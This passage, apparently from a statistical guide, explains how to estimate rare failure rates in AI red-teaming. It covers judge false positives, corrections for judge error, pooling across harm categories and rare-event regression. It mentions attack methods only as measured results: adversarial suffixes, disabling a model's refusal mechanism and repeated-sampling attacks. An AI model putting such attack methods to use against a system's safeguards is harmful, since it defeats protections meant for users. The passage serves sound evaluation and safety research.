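Evaluators usually have another language model, or a simpler classifier, decide which responses count as failures. This judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of acceptable responses it flags. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, the sensitivity is 90% and the false-positive rate is 1%. Of 100,000 responses, 100 are real failures, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 acceptable responses, so only about 8% of its flags are correct, and the reported failure rate is 1.09%, almost eleven times the true rate.

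Even a very good judge has trouble with events this rare. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, a paper on Pinterest's system for measuring banned content, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that about half of all flags are false when the true rate and the false-positive rate are both 0.1%. Missed failures lower the measured rate by at most the share missed, but false flags can raise it to many times the true rate.

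*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight judges to the same 1,040 responses, of which a human annotator had labelled 48 as successful attacks. The last column of the table applies the sensitivity and false-positive rate of four of these judges to a system with a true failure rate of 0.1%.

| Judge | Successes missed, of 48 | False flags, of 992 | Share of flags that would be real at a 0.1% rate |
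|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 4% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 0.6% |

The example's 1% false-positive rate is therefore quite realistic. One annotator assigned the labels using one written criterion, so they are not an absolute standard. Wan and colleagues also attribute some disagreements to different definitions of harm.

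A more complex failure model can make judge errors look like findings about the system. In this experiment, OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 responses from Llama 3, and 32 of them looked like refusals, mostly of requests to make bombs or other weapons. Fitting a model with separate category rates to these labels would make Llama 3 look especially dangerous on weapons. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 labelled successes, and 14 of those were answers to requests for misinformation, so fitting the same model to its labels would make that category look unusually safe. More data would narrow the uncertainty intervals around both wrong estimates.

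Searching for failures also makes false flags more likely. If a judge has a false-positive rate of 1%, a method that makes 100 independent attempts on a prompt has a 63% chance of at least one false success, even if the system always refuses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined such methods, including one that can make up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the output a judge rates most likely to be harmful. Its human raters checked 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged and found 1,437 harmful, or 22%. (The paper's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, contradicting its counts.) The raters saw only flagged responses, so the study does not measure how many harmful ones the judge missed.

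### Correcting the count

If *θ* is the true failure rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate, the expected share of flagged responses is *r* = *sθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*). Solving for *θ* gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies to failure rates:

*θ* = (*r* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate flagged the three failures in the running example. Even if the system never failed, the judge would flag six responses on average. Three is fewer than that, so the corrected failure rate is negative, at −0.56%. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) cut off interval limits that fall outside the range from 0 to 1, which would make the lower limit zero here.

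The corrected failure rate is also very sensitive to *f*. If the false-positive rate were 0.3%, the corrected rate would be 0.22%. An evaluator who checked 200 acceptable responses by hand and found two false flags would have a 95% interval of 0.1% to 3.6% for *f*, which is too wide to tell these cases apart.

Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected estimate. For failure rates, their formula is approximately

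[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)<sup>2</sup>*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + *θ*<sup>2</sup>*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*<sub>1</sub>] / (*s* − *f*)<sup>2</sup>

where *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the numbers of acceptable and failing responses that people have labelled to check the judge. With a true rate of 0.1%, 600 trials and 500 labelled acceptable responses, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, seven times the rate itself. Bringing it down to half the true rate would take about 100,000 trials and 100,000 labelled acceptable responses. Human labels on about 4,000 random responses, if those labels were always right, would achieve the same precision without using the judge at all.

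A poor judge makes the corrected estimate even less stable, because the denominator shrinks and the variance grows as *s* approaches *f*. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a result by Greiner (2003) that the corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one. Suppose the true rate and the false-positive rate are both 0.1%, the sensitivity is 90%, and the evaluator has 600 trials and 200 labelled acceptable responses. The raw share then has a mean squared error of 0.04 squared percentage points, and the corrected one about 0.10. The correction reduces bias but adds variance, because the judge's error rates are extra parameters to estimate. Dobi and colleagues avoid some needless corrections with a rule of thumb, correcting only when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests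 whether agents stay within their authorised scope, reports its corrected rate only as a check on its main results.

Sensitivity is hard to estimate because it requires real failures. Even if a judge caught all three failures in the running example, the exact 95% interval for its sensitivity would start at 29%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, presents software that reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. At a failure rate of 0.5%, a random 15 responses have only a 7% chance of including a failure, so an evaluator studying rare failures needs far more labels.

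An evaluator could borrow labelled failures from another system, but the judge may treat that system's responses differently. On biology questions, Fiedler found that one judge's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate was 0.09 for answers from one model and 0.38 for another. Using the same correction for two models can reverse which one looks better.

A clean result from an unchecked judge provides no upper bound on the failure rate, because the judge could be missing almost every failure. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about a judge that detected only about a fifth of the known failure patterns in customer transaction agents. If a judge's sensitivity were known to be 20% per response, 600 responses without a flag would put the 95% upper bound at 2.5%, compared with 0.5% for a judge that catches every failure.

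Some statistical models estimate the judge's errors and the failure rate together. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes regressions with a term for the effect of using a human or an automated grader. Such a model can combine the evidence properly, but it requires evidence about the judge, usually from human labels. For 600 responses, the simpler and best remedy is for people to check every flagged response and a random sample of the rest, or all 600 if they can.

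### Where simpler models still help

The advice holds up better for questions that an evaluator can answer directly from the red-team sample, such as which of the tested categories fail most often under the tested attacks. Suppose category A truly fails 4% of the time and category B 2%. If each is tested repeatedly with 50 prompts, A has more failures than B in only 61% of tests, they tie in 21%, and B has more in 18%. An evaluator who ranks categories by their separate rates will therefore often direct the next round of safety work at the wrong category. Assuming that categories resemble one another reduces the influence of one or two chance failures, and if a wasted round is about as bad as a missed one, there is little reason to penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

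Large differences in failure rates take less statistical modeling to detect. All eight judges in the experiment by Wan and colleagues agreed that disabling a model's internal refusal mechanism worked far better than adding an adversarial suffix to the prompt, with a measured gap of between 58 and 91 percentage points. They disagreed about which of two models was more vulnerable to the suffix attack, for which the rates based on human labels were 4.2% and 5.0%.

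No published study seems to have fitted simple and complex models to small red-team samples and checked which comes closer to the failure rates in a much larger one. The nearest work is *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), which fitted a mixed model to 20,812 responses from simulated red-teaming, with partial pooling across risk domains, instruction templates and target models. It used the model to study features of the instructions, such as length and the presence of examples, and did not compare levels of complexity. Researchers could make this comparison on a data set of that size by repeatedly drawing 600 responses, fitting each model, and comparing its estimates with the rates in the remaining responses. Humans would need to check the labels, because otherwise the model that appears most accurate might only be the best at predicting the judge's labels.

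## Should harm categories share one failure rate?

Safety teams usually want a failure rate for each kind of harm, because weapon instructions and insults call for different fixes and release decisions. With 50 trials per category, each separate estimate is very noisy, so an evaluator may want to borrow evidence from the other eleven categories. How much to borrow depends on how similar the categories' failure rates are, and three failures provide very little evidence about that.

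### Estimates for category A under each model

The Beta-binomial model is the simplest form of partial pooling. It assumes that the twelve failure rates come from a common Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, and that trials within a category fail independently at that category's rate. For a category with *k* failures in *n* trials, the posterior mean is

(*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*)

This is the formula for a single rate with a prior, but here the prior describes how failure rates vary across categories. The prior's centre is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and its strength, *a* + *b*, is large when the categories are alike. With a centre of 0.5% and a strength of 100, *a* is 0.5. Category A's estimate is then 2.5/150, or 1.7%, and the estimate for a category with no failures is 0.5/150, or 0.33%.

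The table also gives upper limits for these estimates. The limits for separate rates and for one shared rate are exact one-sided confidence bounds, and the two in between are Bayesian limits.

| Model | Estimate for A | 95% upper limit for A | Estimate for a clean category | 95% upper limit for a clean category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rates | 4% | 12.1% | 0% | 5.8% |
| Partial pooling, strength 100 | 1.7% | 3.7% | 0.33% | 1.3% |
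| Partial pooling, strength 1,000 | 0.67% | 1.1% | 0.48% | 0.87% |
| One rate | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 1.3% |

At a strength of 1,000, A's upper limit is lower than under the one-rate model, even though partial pooling allows A to be worse than the rest. The limit is lower because the calculation treats the centre of 0.5% as known, although the evaluator took it from the same three failures. Including the uncertainty about the centre would raise the limit.

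Category A also supplied two of those three failures. Fairall and Glinnan (2026), in *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, a paper on pooling related economic studies, point out that a centre estimated this way includes the group's own data. Without A, the other eleven categories have one failure in 550 trials, or 0.18%. Pulling A's estimate towards 0.18% instead, with a strength of 100, lowers it from 1.7% to 1.5%.

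The model also assumes that the evaluator has no reason before the test to expect one category to be worse than another. Statisticians call such categories exchangeable. If the developer concentrated its safety training on weapons and neglected fraud, the categories aren't exchangeable, and there is little justification for pulling the fraud estimate towards the weapons estimate.

### Where the strength comes from

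Empirical Bayes estimates the centre and strength from the data. The probability of *k* failures in a category, averaged over its unknown rate, is

C(*n*, *k*) B(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*)/B(*a*, *b*)

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes a Beta distribution's probabilities add up to one. Multiplying this over the twelve categories gives a likelihood for *a* and *b*, and the evaluator uses the values that maximise it.

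With the centre fixed at 0.5%, the likelihood in the running example peaks at a strength of about 70 trials, which gives an estimate of 2.0% for A. But the peak is almost flat. The likelihood there is only 1.6 times as high as with a single shared rate, and 2.4 times as high as with a strength of 10. By the usual 95% criterion, the data are compatible with any strength from about 4 trials to infinity.

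The estimated strength also depends on how three failures happen to fall across the categories:

| Failures by category | Best-fitting strength | Estimate for the worst category | Chance of this pattern if all rates are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One each in three categories | Unlimited | 0.5% | 77% |
| Two in one, one in another | About 70 | 2.0% | 23% |
| Three in one | About 10 | 5.1% | 0.7% |

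If one of A's failures had occurred in category C instead, empirical Bayes would have chosen the one-rate model. The pattern in the running example would occur in almost a quarter of three-failure tests even if every category had the same rate, so it is very weak evidence that categories differ.

More failures would quickly settle whether the categories share one rate. With 500 trials per category and the same proportions, A would have 20 failures, B would have 10, and the rest would have none. If the rates were equal, the chance of all 30 failures falling in two categories would be less than one in a billion billion.

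Full Bayes gives the strength its own prior and averages over the possible values instead of choosing one. Suppose the evaluator considers strengths of 10, 100, 1,000 and infinity equally likely before the test. After the test, the probabilities are 16%, 36%, 25% and 23%, so the evaluator has learned very little about the strength. A's estimate, averaged over the four strengths, is 1.4%. It would be 2.4% if the evaluator had initially put 70% on a strength of 10 and 10% on each of the others, and 0.9% if the 70% were on infinity instead.

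Full Bayes represents uncertainty better than empirical Bayes here, because its intervals include the uncertainty about how strongly to pool the categories. The evaluator still has to supply most of the information about how much categories differ. Past evaluations with thousands of failures in comparable categories would be a good source.

### When pooling lowers a category's error

Stein's result concerned the total error across many estimates, but an evaluator may care about one category in particular. Fairall and Glinnan derive the condition for a single group and a fixed centre *c*. If the pooled estimate gives weight *η* to the group's own data, it has a smaller mean squared error than the group's own average when

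(*c* − *p*)<sup>2</sup> < *v*(1 + *η*)/(1 − *η*)

where *p* is the group's true value and *v* is the variance of its own average. In the Beta-binomial model, *η* is *n*/(*a* + *b* + *n*) and *v* is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Writing *s* for the strength *a* + *b*, the condition becomes

(*c* − *p*)<sup>2</sup> < (1 + 2*n*/*s*) *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

With 50 trials and a centre of 0.5%, a pooling strength of 100 lowers the error for any category whose true failure rate is between 0.05% and 4.8%. At a strength of 1,000, that range narrows to between 0.08% and 3.1%. Pooling can help even a category whose true rate is several times the centre, because 50 trials give such a noisy estimate.

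Fairall and Glinnan stress that the amount of pooling that minimises average error across all groups can still increase the error for a group far from the centre.

### How pooling can hide a dangerous category

Suppose category A is the one dangerous category and truly fails 4% of the time. With a strength of 100 and a centre of 0.5%, pooling reduces the mean squared error of A's estimate from 7.7 to 6.3 squared percentage points. But the pooled estimate is below 4% in 99% of tests, because it reaches 4% only if A has at least six failures. The 95% upper limit is also below the true rate in 68% of tests, far more than the nominal 5%.

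Pooling doesn't change the order of the categories in the running example because they all have 50 trials, but it could if the trial counts differed. With a strength of 100, a category with one failure in 10 trials (a raw rate of 10%) gets an estimate of 1.4%, while a category with four failures in 100 trials (4%) gets 2.3%. Pooling moves the category with fewer trials further towards the centre, so an evaluator who tests a new kind of harm only briefly may overlook a high failure rate.

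A prior with heavier tails reduces this danger by allowing a few categories to differ greatly from the rest. One version puts 90% of its weight on the Beta distribution with a strength of 100 and 10% on a uniform distribution. The table shows its effect on a category with 50 trials.

| Failures in 50 trials | Raw rate | Single Beta prior | Heavier-tailed mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
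| 4 | 8% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 20% | 7.0% | 21% |

The mixture barely shrinks the estimated failure rate of a category with ten failures, but it makes little difference to a category with two, because an ordinary category could also produce two failures. It therefore helps keep shrinkage from hiding a large problem that the test has clearly revealed, but it can't do much for category A.

Another approach is to pool only similar categories. Yuan, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Adverse Events Through Bayesian Nonparametric Clustering Across Studies*, criticise earlier drug-safety methods for borrowing equally from all past trials. Their model averages over many ways of dividing patient groups into clusters, giving each cluster one rate and favouring clusters whose members have similar characteristics. They chose the weight of each characteristic by judgement and found the results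 reasonably robust to moderate changes in those weights.

An evaluator could do the same with features of harm categories. If A and B both concerned weapons and the others did not, the weapons cluster would have three failures in 100 trials, or 3%, and the rest would have none in 500. The evaluator would have to choose the features before seeing the results, because afterwards it would be easy to find some resemblance between the two categories that happened to have failures.

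The easiest protection is to report the pooled and separate estimates together. For category A, the report would give two failures in 50 trials, the exact upper bound of 12.1%, and the pooled estimate with its assumed pooling strength. Fairall and Glinnan recommend showing results over a range of pooling strengths. If a developer required an estimate below 2%, A would pass at any strength above about 67 and fail below it. The likelihood peaks almost exactly at that threshold, so the data don't determine whether A passes.

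### What the tests of HiBayES cover

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute for this kind of modelling. In its simpler models, the log-odds of success for each domain come from a normal distribution around a common mean. Larger models add levels, so that subdomain effects vary around a domain effect, and domain effects vary around the overall effect for each language model. The means and standard deviations have their own priors, so the models are fully Bayesian.

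The first of three applications to public benchmarks estimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance at 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items, with intervals only a few percentage points wide. The statistical model's estimate of overall performance was midway between the two domains, whereas a raw average would give most weight to reasoning because it had more items. The second application compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks and found differences similar to those from conventional tests.

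The third used 11,650 observations of four models on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents. For most tasks, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. In a formal comparison, a Beta-binomial model, which let success rates vary between tasks, fitted these results better than an otherwise identical binomial model.

None of these applications involved rare failures or compared estimates with known true rates. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the framework for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, and the announcement page, UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES*, also presents it as reliable with smaller data sets. The applications show that the models can be fitted and give sensible results when there are plenty of successes and failures, but not how accurate the estimates would be with three failures. The closest evidence is the simulation by Bowyer and colleagues, in which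 a Bayesian model for grouped questions had good coverage in small samples at ordinary failure rates.

The priors in the examples would also suit rare failures poorly. In the first application, the standard deviation between domains, in log-odds, has a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1. A standard deviation of 0.1 corresponds to a Beta prior with a strength of about 400 trials at a success rate of 50%, but about 20,000 trials at a failure rate of 0.5%. With the latter, A's estimate would be 0.51%. Thousands of benchmark items were enough to override this prior and separate 47% from 84%, but 50 red-team prompts would be too few to do so.

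The prior for the overall mean is centred on 50% and gives only about a one in 8,000 chance that the overall failure rate is below 1%, so an evaluator of rare failures would need to replace it. Luettgau and colleagues advise users to simulate data from their priors before fitting a model, which would quickly reveal this problem.

Their rule for declaring two systems equivalent can also mislead when one test is small. They treat performance as equivalent when the narrower of two 95% intervals lies entirely inside the wider one, and a small test gives a wide interval. With a uniform prior, the shortest 95% interval after no failures in 50 trials runs from 0 to 5.7%, which contains the whole interval for three failures in 600. The rule would call the two failure rates equivalent, although the first could easily be several times the second.

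### NIST's mixed models

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication numbered AI 800-3, apply generalised linear mixed models to benchmark results. A simple version for one system is

log[*p<sub>i</sub>*/(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)] = *μ* + *u<sub>i</sub>*

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the chance of success on question *i*, *μ* is the system's general ability, and *u<sub>i</sub>* reflects how easy the question is. The *u<sub>i</sub>* come from a normal distribution whose spread the analyst estimates, so the model partially pools the questions just as the Beta-binomial model pools categories.

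Keller and colleagues tested the approach on simulated data and on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. NIST reported narrower intervals, and the estimates were close to simple averages when the model was well specified. The three benchmarks measure ordinary accuracy, and neither NIST's summary nor the abstract mentions a test with rare failures. The gain in precision may not carry over to rare failures, because they provide little information about the spread of *u<sub>i</sub>*, which the model has to estimate.

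The statistical models also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, but the average alone would not have shown that their results on each question were more consistent for word problems about tables than for questions about logical fallacies. The running example has only one response per prompt, so an evaluator cannot separate the two kinds of variation without strong assumptions.

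### Several responses to one prompt

Collecting more responses to each prompt makes the separation possible, but the extra responses are not independent trials. If the first response to a prompt fails, the second is usually more likely to fail too, because the prompt itself may have a high failure rate.

Suppose an evaluator collects *m* responses to each prompt, *N* in total, and the outcomes of any two responses to the same prompt have correlation *ρ*. Each response has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Adding up *m* responses adds *m* of these variances, plus *m*(*m* − 1) correlation terms of size *ρp*(1 − *p*). The variance of the overall observed rate is therefore

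*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing *N* by it gives the effective sample size, using the same formula as for families of similar prompts. In a Beta-binomial model, *ρ* equals 1/(*a* + *b* + 1), so a low pooling strength and a high correlation describe the same heterogeneity. If every prompt has the same failure rate, *ρ* is zero and each response counts as an independent observation. If each prompt either always fails or never fails, *ρ* is 1 and five responses to the same prompt provide no more information than one.

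Suppose a developer collects five responses to each of 300 prompts and reports only that four prompts produced at least one failure. If each of the four produced one failing response, the estimated correlation is about zero and the effective sample size is close to 1,500. If all five responses to each of the four failed, the correlation is 1 and the effective sample size is 300.

In the second case, 20 of the 1,500 responses failed, but those failures came from four prompts. The 95% interval should therefore be the one for four failures in 300 trials, from 0.4% to 3.4%. Treating the responses as independent would give a narrower interval, from 0.8% to 2.1%. The number of failing prompts alone doesn't show which case applies. The developer could fix this by publishing how many prompts produced no failing responses, how many produced one, and so on up to five. An evaluator could also fit a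 Beta-binomial model to the prompts using only these counts.

The correlation probably differs a lot between evaluations. The GAIA results suggest a correlation close to 1, since most tasks always succeeded or always failed. Jones and colleagues found many prompts with small but non-zero failure probabilities, which suggests a lower one. Responses generated with little randomness will be nearly identical, so sampling more of them adds almost no information.

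*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) samples the same safety prompts repeatedly and treats each response as an independent trial. Broadwater acknowledges that shared server conditions could make responses correlated and the uncertainty estimates too optimistic. Independence is often a reasonable approximation for a single prompt. The assumption is a more serious problem when an evaluator combines prompts with different failure rates, because responses to the same prompt are then correlated even if the server handles each request separately.

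Mixed models can allow for this correlation by giving each prompt its own effect. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) does so for prompts repeated under several conditions, including some from SafetyBench. A cluster-robust interval instead estimates the uncertainty from how much the totals vary between prompts, and needs no model of the correlation. In simulations, Hong, Lim and Bae (*Beyond Point Estimates*, 2026) found that such intervals had close to their stated coverage, while methods that ignored clustering underestimated the uncertainty.

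Their theory excludes results of 0% and 100%, however. If no response fails, the totals don't vary and the cluster-robust interval shrinks to a single point, just like the ordinary normal interval. An evaluator can then use the exact bound for the number of prompts. With no failures across 300 prompts, the 95% upper bound on the share of prompts with at least one failure in five responses is 1.0%. The failure rate per response cannot be higher than that share, so the same bound covers it without any assumption about the correlation.

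The choice between more prompts and more responses per prompt depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. For the average failure rate, 1,500 prompts with one response each are at least as good as 300 prompts with five, provided that the correlation *ρ* isn't negative and new prompts cost no more than repeated ones. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 300-prompt design has an effective sample size of only 500. The evaluator needs repeated responses to find out whether failures come from a few dangerous prompts or are spread thinly over many.

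## How many predictors can a handful of failures support?

If failures do come from a few dangerous prompts, the evaluator will want to know what those prompts have in common. A logistic regression can look for shared features by modelling the failure rate *p<sub>i</sub>* of prompt *i* as

log[*p<sub>i</sub>*/(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)] = *β*<sub>0</sub> + *β*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>*i*1</sub> + … + *β<sub>q</sub>x<sub>iq</sub>*

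where the *x* values describe the prompt's *q* features, or predictors. The intercept *β*<sub>0</sub> sets the overall level. Each of the other coefficients is the logarithm of an odds ratio, the factor by which a one-unit increase in the feature multiplies the odds of failure. For rare failures, odds and probabilities are almost equal, so a coefficient of 0.69 means roughly twice the failure rate. The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the coefficients that make the observed results most probable.

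### Separation

Suppose the evaluator uses the twelve harm categories as predictors, with category A as the baseline. The intercept is A's log-odds of failure, ln(2/48) or −3.18, and B's coefficient is −0.71. Category C had no failures, so its best-fitting failure rate is zero, which makes its coefficient minus infinity. Software usually stops after some number of steps and prints a large negative coefficient with a very large standard error, which a reader could mistake for a finding.

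Statisticians call this problem separation. With three failures, it happens easily even when a feature has no effect. If half of the 600 prompts use role play and role play makes no difference, the three failures still have a 25% chance of falling all in the role-play half or all in the other half. If the evaluator tries ten unrelated features of this kind, at least one will separate the data 94% of the time.

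### Why failures limit the model more than trials do

Coefficients are also biased when failures are few. The observed failure rate is right on average, but its logarithm is not. If a test should produce three failures, a sample with one lowers the logarithm by 1.10, while a sample with five raises it by only 0.51. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, give a rough approximation for the bias in the intercept, for a model with one predictor whose coefficient is known:

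(*π* − 0.5)/[*nπ*(1 − *π*)]

where *π* is the average failure rate. For 600 trials at 0.5%, the bias is −0.17, which makes the odds of failure about 15% too low. Even this is generous to maximum likelihood, because about one such test in twenty has no failures at all and gives an intercept of minus infinity.

King and Zeng studied wars using 303,814 yearly records of pairs of countries, 1,042 of which recorded a war. They point out that a record with event probability *π<sub>i</sub>* adds information in proportion to *π<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *π<sub>i</sub>*). For small probabilities this is nearly *π<sub>i</sub>*, so the intercept's precision depends on the expected number of events, as does the precision of a single estimated rate. Their event rate, 0.34%, was about the same as in the running example, but they had roughly 350 times as many events.

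The number of failures also limits how precisely the effect of a feature can be estimated. Suppose two failures occur among 300 role-play prompts and one among 300 other prompts. The estimated odds ratio is 2.0, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.18 to 22. If the evaluator had run 3,000 prompts in each group and still seen two failures in the first and one in the second, the interval would be almost the same.

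Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proved that the precision of the coefficients depends on the number of events when the share of events in the data approaches zero. In one simulation, the number of observations rose from 1,000 to a million while the expected number of events rose from 20 to 160. The mean squared error of the coefficient fell about ninefold, close to the eightfold increase in events rather than the thousandfold increase in observations.

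An evaluator who has to code prompt features by hand can save work by coding every failure but only a sample of the clean prompts. King and Zeng recommend collecting all the events but seldom more than two to five times as many non-events, then correcting the intercept for the imbalance. In another of Wang's simulations, with about 400 events in 100,000 observations, keeping just over a tenth of the non-events was almost as good as keeping them all. But the theorem assumes that the number of events grows without limit, so with three failures it is safer to keep more of the clean prompts.

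### Firth's penalty

In 1993, the statistician David Firth proposed a correction that removes most of the bias in the coefficients and keeps them finite under separation. It multiplies the likelihood by the Jeffreys prior, which for a regression is the square root of the determinant of the information matrix. With only an intercept, the information is *nπ*(1 − *π*), so the method maximises

*π*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *π*)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup> × [*π*(1 − *π*)]<sup>1/2</sup>

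The maximum is at (*k* + ½)/(*n* + 1), which is also the posterior mean under the Jeffreys prior for a single rate. Three failures in 600 trials give an estimate of 0.58%, and no failures in 50 trials give 0.98%.

The extra half failures add up as the model grows. With twelve separate categories, Firth's method estimates 4.9% for A, 2.9% for B and 0.98% for each of the others. These average 1.5%, almost three times the observed rate. *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2016) approximates the average prediction with *q* predictors as (*k* + (*q* + 1)/2)/(*n* + *q* + 1), which is exact in this example. Maximum likelihood doesn't have this problem, because its predictions always average to the observed rate.

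Puhr and colleagues measured the inflation in 45 simulated scenarios, each with 1,000 data sets. Every scenario had ten predictors and more than 20 expected events, with 500 to 3,000 observations and event rates from 1% to 10%. Firth's method overestimated the event rate by up to 19.4%. They propose keeping its coefficients but refitting the intercept so that the predictions average to the observed rate. This also reduced the typical error of individual predictions by up to 16%. A second correction, which adds a predictor to distinguish real observations from the imaginary ones that the penalty implies, reduced that error by up to 23%.

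In the running example, refitting the intercept gives the same estimates as partial pooling with a strength of 100 trials, because both methods add half a failure to each category and bring the average back to 0.5%. For category A, both give 1.7%. If the whole test had no failures, refitting the intercept would set every rate to zero, so the evaluator would need to use the estimates from before the refit or an upper bound.

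King and Zeng proposed raising the predicted probabilities further to account for uncertainty in the coefficients. This adds bias, but their simulations showed a smaller mean squared error, so they preferred this estimator for "the vast majority of applications." Puhr and colleagues found instead that the estimator had the largest errors in almost all of their scenarios, and that its bias in the average prediction was exactly twice that of Firth's method. They take the disagreement as a sign that the estimator's performance depends strongly on the setting, which is a good reason not to use it by default.

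### Ridge penalties and weak priors

Ridge regression subtracts a multiple of the sum of the squared coefficients from the log-likelihood, which pulls them all towards zero. This is equivalent to giving each coefficient a normal prior centred on zero. Puhr and colleagues also tested a weaker default prior that Gelman and three co-authors proposed in 2008. It standardises the predictors, then gives each coefficient a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 2.5, which has much heavier tails than a normal distribution. For a yes-or-no feature, this prior gives a 50% probability that the odds ratio is between 1/12 and 12, so it rules out very little. The intercept has a still weaker prior, with a scale of 10.

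The table shows what happens if all three failures occur among 300 role-play prompts and none among the other 300.

| Method | Failure rate with role play | Failure rate without | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1.00% | 0% | infinite |
| Firth | 1.16% | 0.17% | 7.1 |
| Firth with refitted intercept | 0.88% | 0.12% | 7.1 |
| Cauchy prior, scale 2.5 | 0.89% | 0.14% | 6.3 |
| Ridge, as a normal prior with standard deviation 1 | 0.71% | 0.29% | 2.4 |

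The data are the same in every row, so the differences between the finite odds ratios come entirely from the penalty.

In simulations by Puhr and colleagues, ridge regression gave the most accurate predicted probabilities in 44 of the 45 scenarios. But it overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones, which is a problem for an evaluator looking for the most dangerous type of prompt. Its confidence intervals were also too wide when the predictors had no effect and too narrow when their effects were moderate or large. Puhr and colleagues recommend ridge only when an analyst doesn't need intervals, and otherwise prefer the Cauchy prior or their second correction to Firth's method.

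### The ten-events rule and its replacements

A well-known rule of thumb is that a logistic regression needs at least ten events per variable, where events are the rarer of the two outcomes. Researchers usually trace it to simulations that Peduzzi and colleagues published in 1996. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that the analyst should divide by the number of estimated parameters, so the twelve harm categories count as eleven variables. According to *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies*, a 2014 checklist, the count also includes every candidate predictor and interaction that the analyst examined, so an evaluator who tries 30 features and reports one should count all 30.

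By this rule, three failures cannot support even one predictor. At a failure rate of 0.5%, one predictor would require 2,000 prompts on average, and the eleven category coefficients would require 22,000. Counting trials instead of failures is an easy mistake. *Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss* planned for ten patients per variable and recruited enough of them, but only 18 patients had the outcome. Its six-variable model therefore had three events per variable, and the paper presented it as exploratory.

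The rule of ten events per variable has weak support. Van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues note in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* (2016) that only one of three earlier simulation studies supported it. Their simulations showed that the problems caused by few events per variable also depend on other factors, including the total sample size. In a follow-up, *Sample size for binary logistic prediction models* (2018), van Smeden, Moons and colleagues varied the share of events, the number of candidate predictors and the correlations between them, and measured how well the fitted models predicted new cases.

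The number of predictors a model can support also depends on how common each feature is. Ogundimu, Altman and Collins (2016), in *Adequate sample size for developing prediction models*, examined rare yes-or-no predictors by resampling over two million patient records. In red teaming, such a feature could be a language used in 5% of the prompts. If the language had no effect on failure, there would be a 60% chance that none of ten failures involved it, and in that case its estimated coefficient would be minus infinity.

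Richard Riley and colleagues replaced the rule with formulas that start from how much overfitting the analyst will tolerate. One of them gives the required sample size as

*n* = *q*/[(*S* − 1) ln(1 − *R*<sup>2</sup>/*S*)]

Here *S* is the factor by which the analyst expects to shrink the coefficients so that they predict new cases well, usually 0.9, and *R*<sup>2</sup> is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictors explain. At a failure rate of 0.5%, *R*<sup>2</sup> cannot exceed about 0.061. If the predictors reach 15% of that maximum, one predictor needs about 980 prompts and five failures, and eleven need about 10,800 prompts and 54 failures. If *R*<sup>2</sup> is half as large, these requirements double.

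These formulas are less arbitrary than a fixed ratio, but an evaluator of a new failure mode would have to guess *R*<sup>2</sup>. The defaults can also be unsuitable for rare failures. For example, one requirement is to estimate the overall rate to within a set margin, often five percentage points, and at a failure rate of 0.5% eight prompts would be enough.

### Penalties tuned on small samples

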